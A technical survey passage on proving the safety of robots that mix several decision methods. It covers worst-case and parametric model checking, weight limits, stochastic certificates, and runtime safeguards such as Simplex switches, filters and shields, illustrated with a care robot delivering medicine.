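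A movement can also end early, because the controller stops when it reaches its step limit. Suppose the robot halts 3 m from the bed. The estimate for the bedside is then 0.5, too low to count as being there. According to Kungurtsev and colleagues, their current implementation logs the mismatch and then sets the symbolic state to the location the planner expected. A planner will then propose to deliver, while a fuzzy controller that reads the value 0.5 directly may propose to move closer. If the draw selects the planner's proposal, the robot may let go of the medicine 3 m from the table, unless the delivery movement closes the gap.

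The design makes some sense for a planner alone, because the logged error corrects the target position for the next visit. In a simulation with shifted targets, the corrections settled after 13 to 20 visits. Until then, however, the planner uses a wrong location, and in a mixture the other methods may use a different one. A proof that every method keeps the robot's state in the set C doesn't apply if the methods use different estimates of that state. The simplest repair is to give every method the same state estimate and block delivery until the measured position confirms that the robot is at the bed.

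## Guarantees for any weights and for given weights

Many mixtures have no shared safe set. Even when the model has one, a real robot may slip or misread a sensor whichever method chooses the action. Harm is then always possible, but one can calculate its probability. An *any-weights guarantee* bounds this probability for all mixture weights, even if they change from step to step. A *given-weights guarantee* holds only for stated weights.

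Both calculations start from a finite model with a known probability for every outcome of every action. Harm means reaching one of a chosen set of states, such as those in which the robot touches an obstacle. Breaking a rule can also be defined as reaching certain states if the model's state includes the state of an automaton, a small machine that reads the robot's history one event at a time. Manganaris and colleagues describe how to translate a rule such as "no delivery before the check" into such an automaton.

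### The worst choice at every step

For an any-weights guarantee, one replaces the random draw with a free choice. In every state, an imaginary opponent picks the method that makes harm most likely. The model is then a Markov decision process whose actions are the decision methods. Let Pᵢ(s′ | s) be the probability that the robot moves from state s to state s′ when method i decides. The opponent's probability of causing harm satisfies

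p(s) = maxᵢ Σₛ′ Pᵢ(s′ | s) p(s′)

with p(s) = 1 in the harmful states. A model checker sets p to 0 everywhere else and applies the equation again and again until the values settle.

No weighting can make harm more likely than this opponent does. Suppose that from every state the opponent is at least as likely as the mixture to cause harm within t steps. Over t + 1 steps, the mixture's probability of harm is a weighted average over the methods it might use first. An average can't exceed its largest term, and the opponent picks the method with the largest term, so the bound also holds for t + 1 steps. This is true for any weights, even if they depend on the state, the time or the robot's whole history. The bound also covers drawing one method per task, which is equivalent to an opponent who chooses only once, but it doesn't cover blending.

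The states with p(s) = 0 form the largest shared safe set, so this calculation extends the earlier result from certainty to probabilities. It works well when the methods don't interfere with each other. Suppose a robot must pass through five doorways, and its three methods have a 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% chance of brushing the frame at each doorway, however the robot got there. The opponent always picks the third method, which causes contact in 1.5% of runs. Equal weights cause contact in 1.0% of runs, so the bound that covers every weighting is only 0.5 percentage points higher.

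In the obstacle example, where method A moves the robot 0.1 m left at each of ten steps and method B moves it 0.1 m right, the worst-case collision probability is 1 because the opponent can alternate between A and B, so that the robot drives straight into the obstacle. This bound is correct but useless to a designer who plans to give A a weight of 0.99, which makes collisions very rare.

### The failure probability as a formula

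If the weights are fixed, the opponent has no choices. The robot moves from s to s′ with probability Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(s′ | s), so the model is a Markov chain, and a model checker can compute its failure probability. Parametric model checking keeps the weights as symbols and produces a formula that gives the failure probability for any fixed weights. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) surveys the methods.

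A small case from the medication task shows what such a formula can reveal. The robot is holding a medicine it has not checked. The planner, with weight w, would check it. The learned policy, with weight v, would deliver it unchecked. The fuzzy controller, with weight u, would wait, after which the robot draws again. The probability p of an unchecked delivery satisfies

p = v + u·p, so p = v / (1 − u) = v / (v + w)

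Suppose the learned policy has a weight of 5%. If the planner has 80% and the fuzzy controller 15%, the robot delivers the medicine unchecked in 5.9% of cases. If the planner has 15% and the fuzzy controller 80%, it does so in 25% of cases. The fuzzy controller makes the robot wait, and every wait gives the learned policy another chance to act. Limiting the learned policy's weight is therefore not enough here, because the risk depends on its weight relative to that of the planner, which would prevent the unchecked delivery.

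The software handles larger chains the same way. It removes states one at a time and connects each removed state's predecessors directly to its successors. If a state leads back to itself, the software also rescales the probabilities, which is the division by 1 − u above. Jansen and colleagues report that this took about 90 seconds to produce a formula of 4,640 terms for a circuit model with about 300,000 states. The amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of parameters. The exponential growth hardly matters for three methods with the same weights in every state, because the weights sum to 1 and only two of them are free parameters. If every state has its own weights, the formula soon becomes too large to compute.

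For a per-task draw no model checker is needed beyond the one for each method. The failure probability is the weighted average of the methods' own failure probabilities:

F = w₁F₁ + … + wₙFₙ

If A fails in 0.1% of tasks and B in 5%, the robot can use B for up to about 18% of tasks and keep the overall failure rate within 1%. A mixture that picks one method per task never fails more often than its worst method, a considerable advantage over picking a method at each step.

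### How much weight the minor method can have

In the obstacle example, let q be the weight of B. The robot collides if it draws B between three and seven times in ten steps, so the failure probability is

f(q) = 120q³(1−q)⁷ + 210q⁴(1−q)⁶ + 252q⁵(1−q)⁵ + 210q⁶(1−q)⁴ + 120q⁷(1−q)³

If the designer accepts a collision in 1% of passes, B may have a weight of about 4.75%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a weight of just under 0.96%. Making the limit a hundred times stricter reduces the permitted weight only by a factor of about five, because a collision takes at least three draws of B, and its probability is therefore roughly 120q³ when B's weight q is small.

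These limits also depend on the decision rate. With a hundred steps of 1 cm, B can have a weight of up to about 16% under the 1% limit. A designer who tunes the weights on a fast controller and then slows it down could exceed the limit without changing the weights.

A rule such as "at most 4.75%" also assumes that more weight on B means more risk, which is true here only up to a weight of one half. Beyond that, f falls again, reaching zero at q = 1 because B alone is safe. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) presents an algorithm that looks for an ordering of the states that would establish that a failure probability only rises, or only falls, with a parameter. It also points out that deciding this is in general as hard as finding the right parameter values.

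There is a much cruder bound that needs no model of B. If A alone is safe, harm requires at least one draw of B, and over n steps the probability of that is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 1% and ten steps, the bound is 9.6%, about 840 times the true value of 0.011%. The designer would have to cut B's weight to 0.1% to bring the bound down to 1%. With q = 1% and a hundred steps, the bound rises to 63%, while the true probability is practically zero. The bound is so high because it counts every run with a stray step as a failure, though in most robots a single stray step doesn't cause one.

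The bound improves a great deal if we also check the 56 sequences of ten draws in which B comes up at most twice. The robot clears the obstacle in all of them, so harm requires at least three draws of B. At q = 1% this happens in 0.011% of passes, so the improved bound is practically equal to the true value. For a real robot, it may be easier to show that the main method recovers from any two stray actions than to model completely what the minor method does.

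### Weights within a range

A guarantee can also cover all weights within stated intervals, a practical middle ground between one exact set of weights and all possible weights. The usual technique, *parameter lifting*, gives every state its own copy of each weight and lets an opponent set each copy to the lowest or highest value in its interval. This produces another Markov decision process. If the opponent can't exceed the permitted failure probability, the guarantee holds for all weights in those intervals.

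The technique loses some precision. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a failure occurs with probability p(1 − p)r, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and r between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 17.5%, at p = 0.5 and r = 0.7. Lifting gives 29.4%, because the opponent can set p to 0.6 at the step where a high value raises the risk and to 0.3 at the step where a low value does. To confirm a limit of 20%, the software therefore has to split the range into smaller pieces and check each one, which takes at least six checks. Heck and colleagues first merge steps that depend on the same parameter, so that a single check is enough.

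However, if the robot's weights vary from state to state, 29.4% is the right answer and 17.5% would be too optimistic. The copies used in lifting make it imprecise for fixed weights, but a designer needs them if the weights might change.

In the obstacle example, lifting loses almost no precision. If B's weight never exceeds 4.75%, the collision probability is at most 1% however the weight varies below that limit, because the opponent can do no better than keep it at the maximum until B has been chosen three times. The limit has to apply to the same method throughout. A robot that gives A a weight of 99% for five steps and then gives B 99% for the next five always has one dominant method, but it almost always hits the obstacle.

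According to Jansen and colleagues, ordinary lifting is practical only up to about fifteen parameters, unless the parameters hardly interact. Heck and colleagues used the merging step to solve a benchmark with 100 parameters in two seconds, whereas without that step the software ran for more than an hour on a version with five.

Their method also handles weight ranges that include zero, which ordinary lifting excludes. In the medicine example, if the planner's weight is zero and the learned policy has any positive weight, the robot will eventually deliver the medicine unchecked, so p = 1. If the policy's weight is also zero, the robot waits forever and p = 0. A result for weights of at least 0.001 therefore doesn't cover a weight of zero.

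### Bringing a network into the model

All of this requires a list of what each method does in each state. No such list exists for a neural network with continuous inputs, but a cautious approximation can replace it. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into cells and use a network verifier to find every action the network could choose in each cell. They then assume that the network takes the most dangerous of these actions and that each random outcome leads to the most dangerous cell it could reach.

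They applied this to networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft approaches. Each network has four inputs, nine possible outputs and five layers of 25 neurons. They model the pilot pessimistically, so the aircraft responds to an instruction one second late and, in 20% of cases, accelerates in the wrong direction.

Katz and colleagues bounded the probability of a collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, a division into 340,000 cells gave an upper bound of 100%, which is true of any controller. They then split the cells whose possible successors differed most in risk, which lowered the bound to 3.05% with 8.9 million cells and 2.68% with 12 million. For the full problem, they proved that the probability is below 6.05% from every starting situation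 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

The 6% bound applies to the worst starting cell, in which both aircraft are descending fast, and to a pilot who often does the opposite of what the system advises, so it is not as poor for aviation as it may sound. The result was also consistent with simulation, where the estimated probabilities were lower but followed the same pattern. The method also exposed a programming error in the way the networks had been produced.

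The same recursion extends to a mixture. Write Aᵢ(c) for the set of actions that method i could propose in cell c, and T(c′ | c, a) for the cautious transition probabilities. With given weights, an upper bound on the probability of harm is

p(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ · max over a in Aᵢ(c) of Σ_c′ T(c′ | c, a) p(c′)

For a guarantee with given weights, the weights stay fixed and the opponent exploits only the uncertainty about what each method does. For a guarantee that holds for any weights, one replaces the weighted sum with the maximum over the methods i. The analysis represents a planner or a fuzzy controller by its own list of possible actions in each cell, and these lists may be exact.

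This is hard to use on a care robot because, in the worst case, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A mixture needs more inputs than any one of its methods, because its state must include what each method stores. Katz and colleagues say their approach will not scale to controllers that work from camera images.

### Two stable controllers and three different answers

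Some controllers have to bring a machine to rest, for example by settling an arm at a handover position. For this task, guarantees that sound alike can disagree about the same mixture. Take two controllers under which the machine's state x = (x₁, x₂) changes at every step according to x⁺ = A₁x or x⁺ = A₂x, with

A₁ = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [1, 0.5]]

Under A₁, x₂ halves at every step. It feeds into x₁ for a while, but then x₁ also decays toward zero. A₂ does the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped, so each controller alone brings the machine to rest from any starting state.

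**Worst case.** Applying A₂ and then A₁ multiplies the state by

A₁A₂ = [[1.25, 0.5], [0.5, 0.25]]

whose larger eigenvalue is 0.75 + √0.5, or about 1.457. Alternating the controllers therefore makes the state grow by nearly half every two steps, without end. There is no any-weights guarantee of stability.

**Mean square.** Now suppose the robot draws A₁ with probability w at every step. Let a, b and c be the averages of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² over many runs. Multiplying out the updates gives

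a⁺ = 0.25a + w(b + c)

b⁺ = 0.25b + 0.5wc + 0.5(1 − w)a

c⁺ = 0.25c + (1 − w)(a + b)

In the long run, these averages change by a factor of 0.25 + λ per step, where λ is the largest solution of λ³ − 2w(1 − w)λ − 0.5w(1 − w) = 0. The factor exceeds 1 when w(1 − w) > 27/128, which holds for weights between about 0.302 and 0.698. At w = 0.5, the mean square grows by 5.9% per step.

**Single runs.** Yet at w = 0.5 almost every run comes to rest. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are not negative, and let t = x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Then A₁ multiplies the sum x₁ + x₂ by 1.5 − t, and A₂ multiplies it by 0.5 + t. The expected change in the logarithm of the sum is

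½ log[(1.5 − t)(0.5 + t)]

The two factors add up to 2, so their product is at most 1, and it equals 1 only at t = 0.5. After the first step t is never 0.5, because A₁ always leaves it at ⅔ or more and A₂ at ⅓ or less. The product is then at most 35/36, so the logarithm of the sum falls by at least 0.014 per step on average, and by the law of large numbers the sum goes to zero with probability 1. Negative starting values don't change this, because the entries of both matrices are non-negative and mixed signs can only make the terms cancel.

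The following table compares three weights. The middle columns give long-run rates per step.

| Weight of A₁ | Mean of the state | Mean square | Single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | shrinks by 10% | shrinks by 8.6% | come to rest |
| 0.4 | shrinks by 1.0% | grows by 4.4% | come to rest |
| 0.5 | stays constant | grows by 5.9% | come to rest |

The disagreement comes from rare runs. About one run in 500,000 alternates perfectly for its first twenty steps, by which time the state has grown roughly fortyfold. Such runs are too rare to affect typical behavior, but their squared states are large enough to dominate the average.

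The column for the mean applies to blending. The eigenvalues of the blended matrix wA₁ + (1 − w)A₂ are 0.5 ± √(w(1 − w)), which are below 1 for every weight except 0.5. At 0.5, the machine settles at the average of its two starting values instead of zero.

With the same weights, the mixture can be unstable in the worst case and in mean square even though almost every run converges. Convergence of almost every run is enough if the arm only has to stop eventually, but not if a single outward swing could injure someone, because it doesn't limit how far the arm swings before it comes to rest.

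### Certificates for systems with chance

The sum x₁ + x₂ does provide such a limit. At w = 0.5, its expected value after the next step equals its present value, because 0.5(1.5 − t) + 0.5(0.5 + t) = 1. A quantity that never rises in expectation is called a *supermartingale*, and it is used for random systems much as a Lyapunov function is used for deterministic ones. By a classical inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches β times its starting value is at most 1/β, so the sum grows a hundredfold in at most 1% of runs.

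Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use this principle for machines that move continuously under random disturbances. Their certificate is a function V of the state that is

- never negative,
- at most 1 in every starting state,
- at least β in every unsafe state, and
- falling in expectation everywhere else until the machine reaches its goal.

If such a V exists, the machine reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β, and proving this doesn't require simulating or enumerating the runs.

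The guarantee for a mixture depends largely on whether the methods share the certificate V. When a method is drawn at each step, the expected next value of V is the weighted average of its expected next values under the individual methods. If the same V satisfies the conditions for every method, it therefore satisfies them for every weighting, including weights that change. This any-weights guarantee is the probabilistic counterpart of the shared safe set. If V satisfies the conditions only for the averaged motion, the guarantee holds only for the weights used in that average. For A₁ and A₂, only this weaker guarantee is possible. No function that grows without limit away from rest is non-increasing under both matrices, because such a function would keep the alternating sequence from escaping.

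A shared V also covers blending in the setting of Kong and colleagues if the command enters the equation of motion linearly. Their random disturbance does not depend on the command, so the expected rate of change of V under a blend is again the average of its rates under the individual methods.

Finding V is the difficult part. The standard procedure, as *VeRecycle* (2025) describes it, searches for a neural network to serve as the certificate and corrects it with counterexamples. Kong and colleagues instead build the proof into the training. They divide the state space into cells, bound the network's violation of each condition in each cell, and train until these bounds total zero, so the certificate is valid everywhere. This works for up to five state variables. For systems with at least ten, they offer a weaker version based on random samples, which shows with high confidence that the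 conditions hold outside a small region. It gives no assurance inside that region, so a robot whose path crosses it may have no guarantee.

To prove 99% safety, V must be a hundred times as large in unsafe states as at the start, and to prove 99.9999%, a million times as large. Networks with such steep outputs are hard to verify. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) therefore use a logarithmic form of the certificate, which takes exponentially smaller values. With it they verified learned policies up to 99.9999%.

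Certificates can also show that a robot keeps doing its job. Take the requirement that if requests for medicine keep coming, deliveries keep happening too. Here the certificate has to fall by at least a fixed amount, in expectation, whenever a request is open and no delivery takes place. It must not rise in expectation in other states, except that a delivery may reset it to a higher value. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, found that reinforcement learning can produce such a function as a by-product. If the reward is 1 in the states that count as success and 0 elsewhere, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, then

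W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is a valid certificate, where V(s) is now the expected discounted reward from state s. The theorem assumes that the policy meets the requirement with probability 1 and that the expected time to success, counted from the open requests, stays below a fixed limit. One still has to check the conditions on W afterwards.

The theorem allows policies that choose at random, so it also applies to a per-step mixture with fixed weights. However, the value function must be computed for the mixture, because the one from the learned policy's training describes a robot controlled by that policy alone. Abate and colleagues also prove their result for continuous state spaces, but they have tested it only on finite grid worlds, where they could solve for V exactly.

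### Replacing the mixture with one network

If a mixture is too complicated to verify, one can train a single network to imitate it and verify that network instead. In *Cocktail*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) use reinforcement learning to find state-dependent weights for blending the commands of two existing controllers for the same machine. The weights need not sum to 1 and may be negative, so the blended command can fall outside the range of the two controllers' commands. Wang and colleagues then train one network to reproduce the blended command.

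The training also keeps the network's *Lipschitz constant* low, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. Verifiers approximate a network piece by piece, and they need fewer and simpler pieces when its output changes slowly. To keep the constant low, the researchers penalise large weights and train partly on inputs shifted in the direction that most increases the error.

They tested the results from 500 random starting states on each of three simulated machines. The table gives the percentage of starts from which the machine stayed safe:

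| Machine | Single controllers | Learned switching | Blend | Final network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator (2 state variables) | 85.0 and 79.4 | 88.4 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Three-variable system | 91.0 and 88.6 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| Cart with pole (4 state variables) | 81.6 and 84.0 | 90.4 | 99.0 | 98.6 |

In simulation, the blend clearly outperforms both its components and a learned rule for switching between them, and the network that imitates it performs almost as well. The formal proofs cover much less. For the oscillator, the researchers computed a set of states that the system never leaves under the final network's control. This took about 32 minutes, compared with about 11 hours for a network that imitated the blend without the special training. For the three-variable system, they proved the final network safe for 15 steps from a starting box only 0.005 to 0.01 wide in each direction.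 The verifier crashed after 12 steps on the network without the special training. They report no proof for the cart, and they consider current tools unable to verify the blend itself.

The final network controls the machine, so a proof about the network is enough, even though it doesn't apply to the blend the network imitates. The drawback is that the network has no blending weights to adjust, so anyone who wants to give one controller more influence has to train and verify a new network.

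The imitation method also has to suit the kind of mixture. Wang and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the network's command and the mixture's, which is smallest on average when the network outputs the mixture's mean command in each state. That mean is the correct command for a blend, but using it for a per-step draw would turn the draw into a blend, which collides every time in the obstacle example with equal weights.

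## A runtime safeguard behind the mixture

The methods so far try to establish what the mixture itself will do. A designer can instead let the mixture propose any action and verify only the component between its proposals and the motors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its plan for runtime safety on this idea because realistic learned systems still cannot be verified completely.

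A runtime safeguard saved a student pilot in May 2016. He had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell about 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before its collision avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes this rescue and explains why the approach also suits autonomous machines. The proof covers only the safeguard, so it doesn't get harder when the main controller becomes more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when that controller changes. The mixture's weights could therefore change without a new proof.

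### One decision, step by step

The best-known safeguard of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*. Its inventors meant it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating control software during operation, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts. It has four parts: an unverified controller (here the whole mixture), a monitor that tracks the robot's state, a decision rule, and a backup controller that someone has proved safe. In every control period:

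1. The mixture proposes an action.
2. The monitor computes all the states the robot could be in at the end of the period if it carried out this action.
3. The decision rule tests whether the backup could still keep the robot safe from every one of these states.
4. If so, the robot carries out the proposal. If not, the backup takes over.

The third step has to look ahead because a robot can be unharmed but already unable to avoid harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time.

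A state is *recoverable* if the backup, starting there, keeps the robot out of harm for good. A robot that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, because the safeguard accepts a proposed command only if it leads to another recoverable state, and otherwise the backup acts from the current one. This guarantee holds for any weights, and also for blended commands, because the test applies to the final command. A shared safe set requires every method to keep the robot inside it, whereas this safeguard requires only the backup to keep the robot in recoverable states.

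The difference is large in the obstacle example, where the shared safe set began 1.5 m to the side with ten steps to go. A backup that always steers away from the line by 0.1 m per step reaches the required 0.5 m in time if |y| + 0.1n ≥ 0.5, where y is the current offset in metres and n is the number of steps left. The starting point on the line is therefore recoverable.

With this safeguard, the robot never collides under a per-step draw, whatever the weights. The safeguard intervenes in exactly the passes that would otherwise end in a collision, because a robot that leaves the recoverable states can no longer avoid one. It intervenes in 7.0% of passes with a weight of 0.9 on A and in 89.1% at equal weights, where the backup replaces about two of the ten actions on average.

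*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) distinguishes monitors that query a learned estimate of how safe a state is from monitors that simulate the proposed action followed by the backup's actions. In its experiments, the learned estimate greatly reduced safety violations during training but gave no formal guarantee.

### Switches, filters and shields

Simplex is a switch, which discards a rejected command completely. A *safety filter* changes the command as little as possible. One common type solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

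minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² subject to ∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αb(x)

Here u_prop is the proposed command, and the constraint is the control barrier condition, which limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of its safe set. Suppose the robot is 0.2 m from the margin around an obstacle, α is 1 per second, and the mixture commands 0.5 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.3 m/s to the left. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, whereas switching to a braking backup would reduce both to zero.

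Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that filters can chatter, meaning that the command jumps rapidly back and forth. They also note that a Simplex switch restricts the main controller to the region for which the backup is certified, which may be much smaller than necessary.

Some designs combine the two. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) passes safe commands unchanged, searches for the closest safe command when a proposal is unsafe, and uses a fallback policy only if it finds none. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) instead trains a network to add a correction to each command, favoring small corrections. Training this network on top of an already finished policy took about four hours.

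A filter needs commands that can be adjusted by small amounts, so it suits speeds and forces at the motor level. The planner's actions, such as "deliver the medicine", can't be adjusted this way. The planner's level needs a *shield*, which removes forbidden actions from the list before the robot chooses. The shield must also look ahead, because a trip that breaks no rule in itself can leave the robot with too little charge to reach a charger.

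Removing an action also affects which action the robot draws. In the medicine example, the robot delivered the medicine unchecked in 25% of cases when the fuzzy controller, which only makes it wait, had a weight of 80%. If a shield forbids unchecked delivery and makes the robot draw again, the robot never delivers the medicine unchecked. It eventually draws the planner's check, unless the planner has a weight of zero, in which case it waits forever.

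### Every route to the motors

In the care robot of Kungurtsev and colleagues, one version of the fuzzy controller sends commands straight to the motors, bypassing model predictive control and its obstacle constraints. If the mixture includes this version, a robot that draws a controller from the mixture at every step will eventually use it. The motor-level safeguard therefore has to come after both model predictive control and the fuzzy controller's direct commands, so that every command passes through it before reaching the motors.

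A shield has the same gap. It identifies a delivery by its name in the list of actions, so it would miss one made through a direct command to open the gripper. The motor-level safeguard should therefore also enforce the most important symbolic rules, for example by keeping the gripper closed near the bed until the robot has checked what it is holding.

### Checking plans instead of proving the backup

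A good backup may be hard to verify, especially if it uses a neural network or model predictive control. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that doesn't require a verified backup. The system always stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked, and the backup only generates candidate replacements.

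At each step, the main controller proposes one command. The backup extends it into a sequence, such as "take this step, then brake". A decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the machine stays safe throughout and could repeat the last command forever without harm. If the module accepts the sequence, it replaces the one stored earlier. If it rejects the sequence or runs out of time, it keeps the earlier one. Either way, the machine carries out the first command in the stored sequence and moves on to the next.

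The safety proof is again by induction. The stored command sequence is safe at the start. Each step either replaces it with another safe sequence or executes its first command, leaving a remainder that is safe from the next state. The machine therefore stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided the decision module is correct.

A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which guarantees that the main controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe continuation, the backup always finds such a continuation, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

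In their first case study, simulated robots on a circle swap sides. Both controllers use model predictive control, and the researchers limited the number of optimisation steps to make them unreliable. In a run with seven robots, the backup suggested paths that crossed, and the stored sequence brought the robots to safety. In a run with twelve, the module rejected ten proposals, but all the robots still reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

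The care robot's model predictive control may fail to find a solution at the next step. If the robot always stored a checked sequence that ends in a stop, it could follow that sequence instead.

The second case study is a group of simulated F-16s that fly towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The main controller sends each aircraft straight across, which would cause a collision in the middle. The backup uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have analysed this system mostly for two aircraft, so the backup is unreliable here as well. The decision module works in two-second steps and requires a separation of 1,500 feet. The table shows how close the nearest two aircraft came:

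| Aircraft | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but made the aircraft take much larger detours. With fifteen aircraft, the system had 240 state variables, far more than any tool could handle in the closed-loop proofs described earlier. The aircraft moved as if around a roundabout, though nobody had programmed them to.

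These results depend on the simulation matching the module's model exactly. A margin of half a foot would be negligible in real air. Computing time could also be a problem. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor core could simulate fifteen aircraft only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. If the checks took too long, the aircraft would remain safe on their stored plans, but at the start those plans only keep them flying in circles.

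### Two levels that switch together

A safeguard at the planner's level may depend on what the motor level can guarantee. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this dependence for a simulated rover that has no map and must visit a series of targets without hitting an obstacle or running out of charge.

When the charge gets low, the backup at the planning level sends the rover to the last power station it passed. This works only if the rover can get there on its remaining charge, which the normal navigation controller doesn't guarantee. A second navigation controller therefore retraces the recorded path, so that the return costs at most 1 + ε times as much energy as the way out. The planning level switches to its backup as soon as

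B ≤ E_out + E_turn + E_back + (1 + ε)F

where B is the remaining charge and F is the energy used since the last station. The other terms cover one more planning period of driving, a half turn, and the way back from that extra stretch. When the planning level switches, it forces the navigation level to switch as well.

In the simulation, the rover turned back with a charge of 29.07 out of 100 and reached the station with 0.07 left. The rule wastes almost no charge, but Phan and colleagues had assumed no errors and set ε to zero. By their formula, the outward trip had used at least 23.5 units. If the return trip had used 1% more charge than expected, the rover would have run out before reaching the station.

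A care robot with such a safeguard has to suspend the draw among controllers while it drives to a charger. Otherwise, the learned policy could use up the charge reserved in the calculation for the return.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

Some safeguards rely on a barrier function that is a neural network, and proving that this function is valid everywhere may take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check it only where the system might go next.

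At every step, their monitor computes a region that contains all the states the system could reach within a fixed time. This requires a model of the system and the limits on the commands, but no knowledge of the controller, so the controller could be a mixture. If the region touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the barrier conditions along the part of the safe set's edge that lies inside the region. The network is piecewise linear, so each check involves only a small set of linear inequalities. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

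They tested this on a simulated satellite with six state variables that receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds for the smallest network and hadn't finished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it checked 20 seconds ahead. For an invalid certificate with sixteen layers, the monitor found a fault in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

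The guarantee requires every check to finish before the next observation, and an average check time can't establish that. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the fail-safe response may come too late if the system is already close to the edge of its safe set.

### Tests on physical robots

A policy trained to be safe still needs a safeguard. In simulated tests reported in *CarryOn* (2026), a policy trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still committed a violation in 52.6% of episodes. *CarryOn* also tests a shield on a real robot that had learned to move a carrot without obstacles in the way. When the researchers added an obstacle, the robot completed the task without contact in all 20 runs with the shield and in none of the 20 runs without it. Even 20 successes out of 20 can't rule out a failure rate of several percent.

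*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a Simplex switch to a path-following controller trained by reinforcement learning. The switch kept the robot's deviation from the path below the intended limit of 0.9 m. The researchers also ran the system on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled outdoor robot. Once the backup controller takes over, it must stay in control for 12.45 seconds before the learned controller can return.

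Jäger and colleagues use several backups and switch between them during operation, which gives the main controller more freedom to act. They tested this in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and that the safeguard also protected it from an unverified controller trained to imitate examples.

Simplex assumes that the robot starts in a recoverable state, but a hard push can put it in a state it can't recover from. *FAITH* (2026) addresses this with a learned filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. If the filter finds no safe action, it aims for the least predicted harm. In a demonstration, the robot recovered its balance after a light push and avoided the boxes around it. The filter has no formal guarantee, and the paper reports no statistics for the physical robot.

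### Models, sensors and goals

Hobbs and colleagues stress that a safeguard's guarantee no longer holds if the robot deviates significantly from the model. This matters for the care robot because its motion includes a small gyroscopic effect that it has to learn during operation. A safeguard can account for such errors by planning for a range of outcomes, as Mehmood and colleagues did for seven robots with slightly uncertain motion. Their calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. But the guarantee then holds only if the true error lies within the assumed range, and a wider range leaves the mixture with fewer acceptable commands.

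The sensors can fail too. In a physical test in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), one camera provided input to both the policy and the shield. If a shared camera misses a hand on the table, the policy may steer the arm into it and the shield won't intervene. A separate sensor for the safeguard, even one as simple as a contact strip, reduces this risk.

Safeguards are also limited to rules about what must never happen. A shield can ensure that the robot never delivers a medicine it hasn't checked. But if the check misreads the label, the robot can still deliver the wrong medicine.

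A requirement to deliver the medicine eventually is harder still to enforce, because no single step violates it and so nothing triggers the safeguard. Phan and colleagues show that a safeguard can enforce a deadline if the backup can finish the remaining tasks within a known time. The safeguard lets the main controller act until only that much time is left, then switches to the backup. They outline a proof but report no experiment, and their design requires a map, stationary obstacles and enough charge. Under similar conditions, a safeguard could enforce delivery before noon.

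### When the draw keeps triggering the backup

A method with a small weight can still leave the backup in control for much of the time if its proposals trigger the backup. Suppose a robot decides once a second, the learned policy has a weight of 10%, and half of its proposals fail the safety test. The mixture then acts for 20 seconds on average before the backup takes over. If the backup stays in control for 12.45 seconds each time, it controls the robot 38% of the time.

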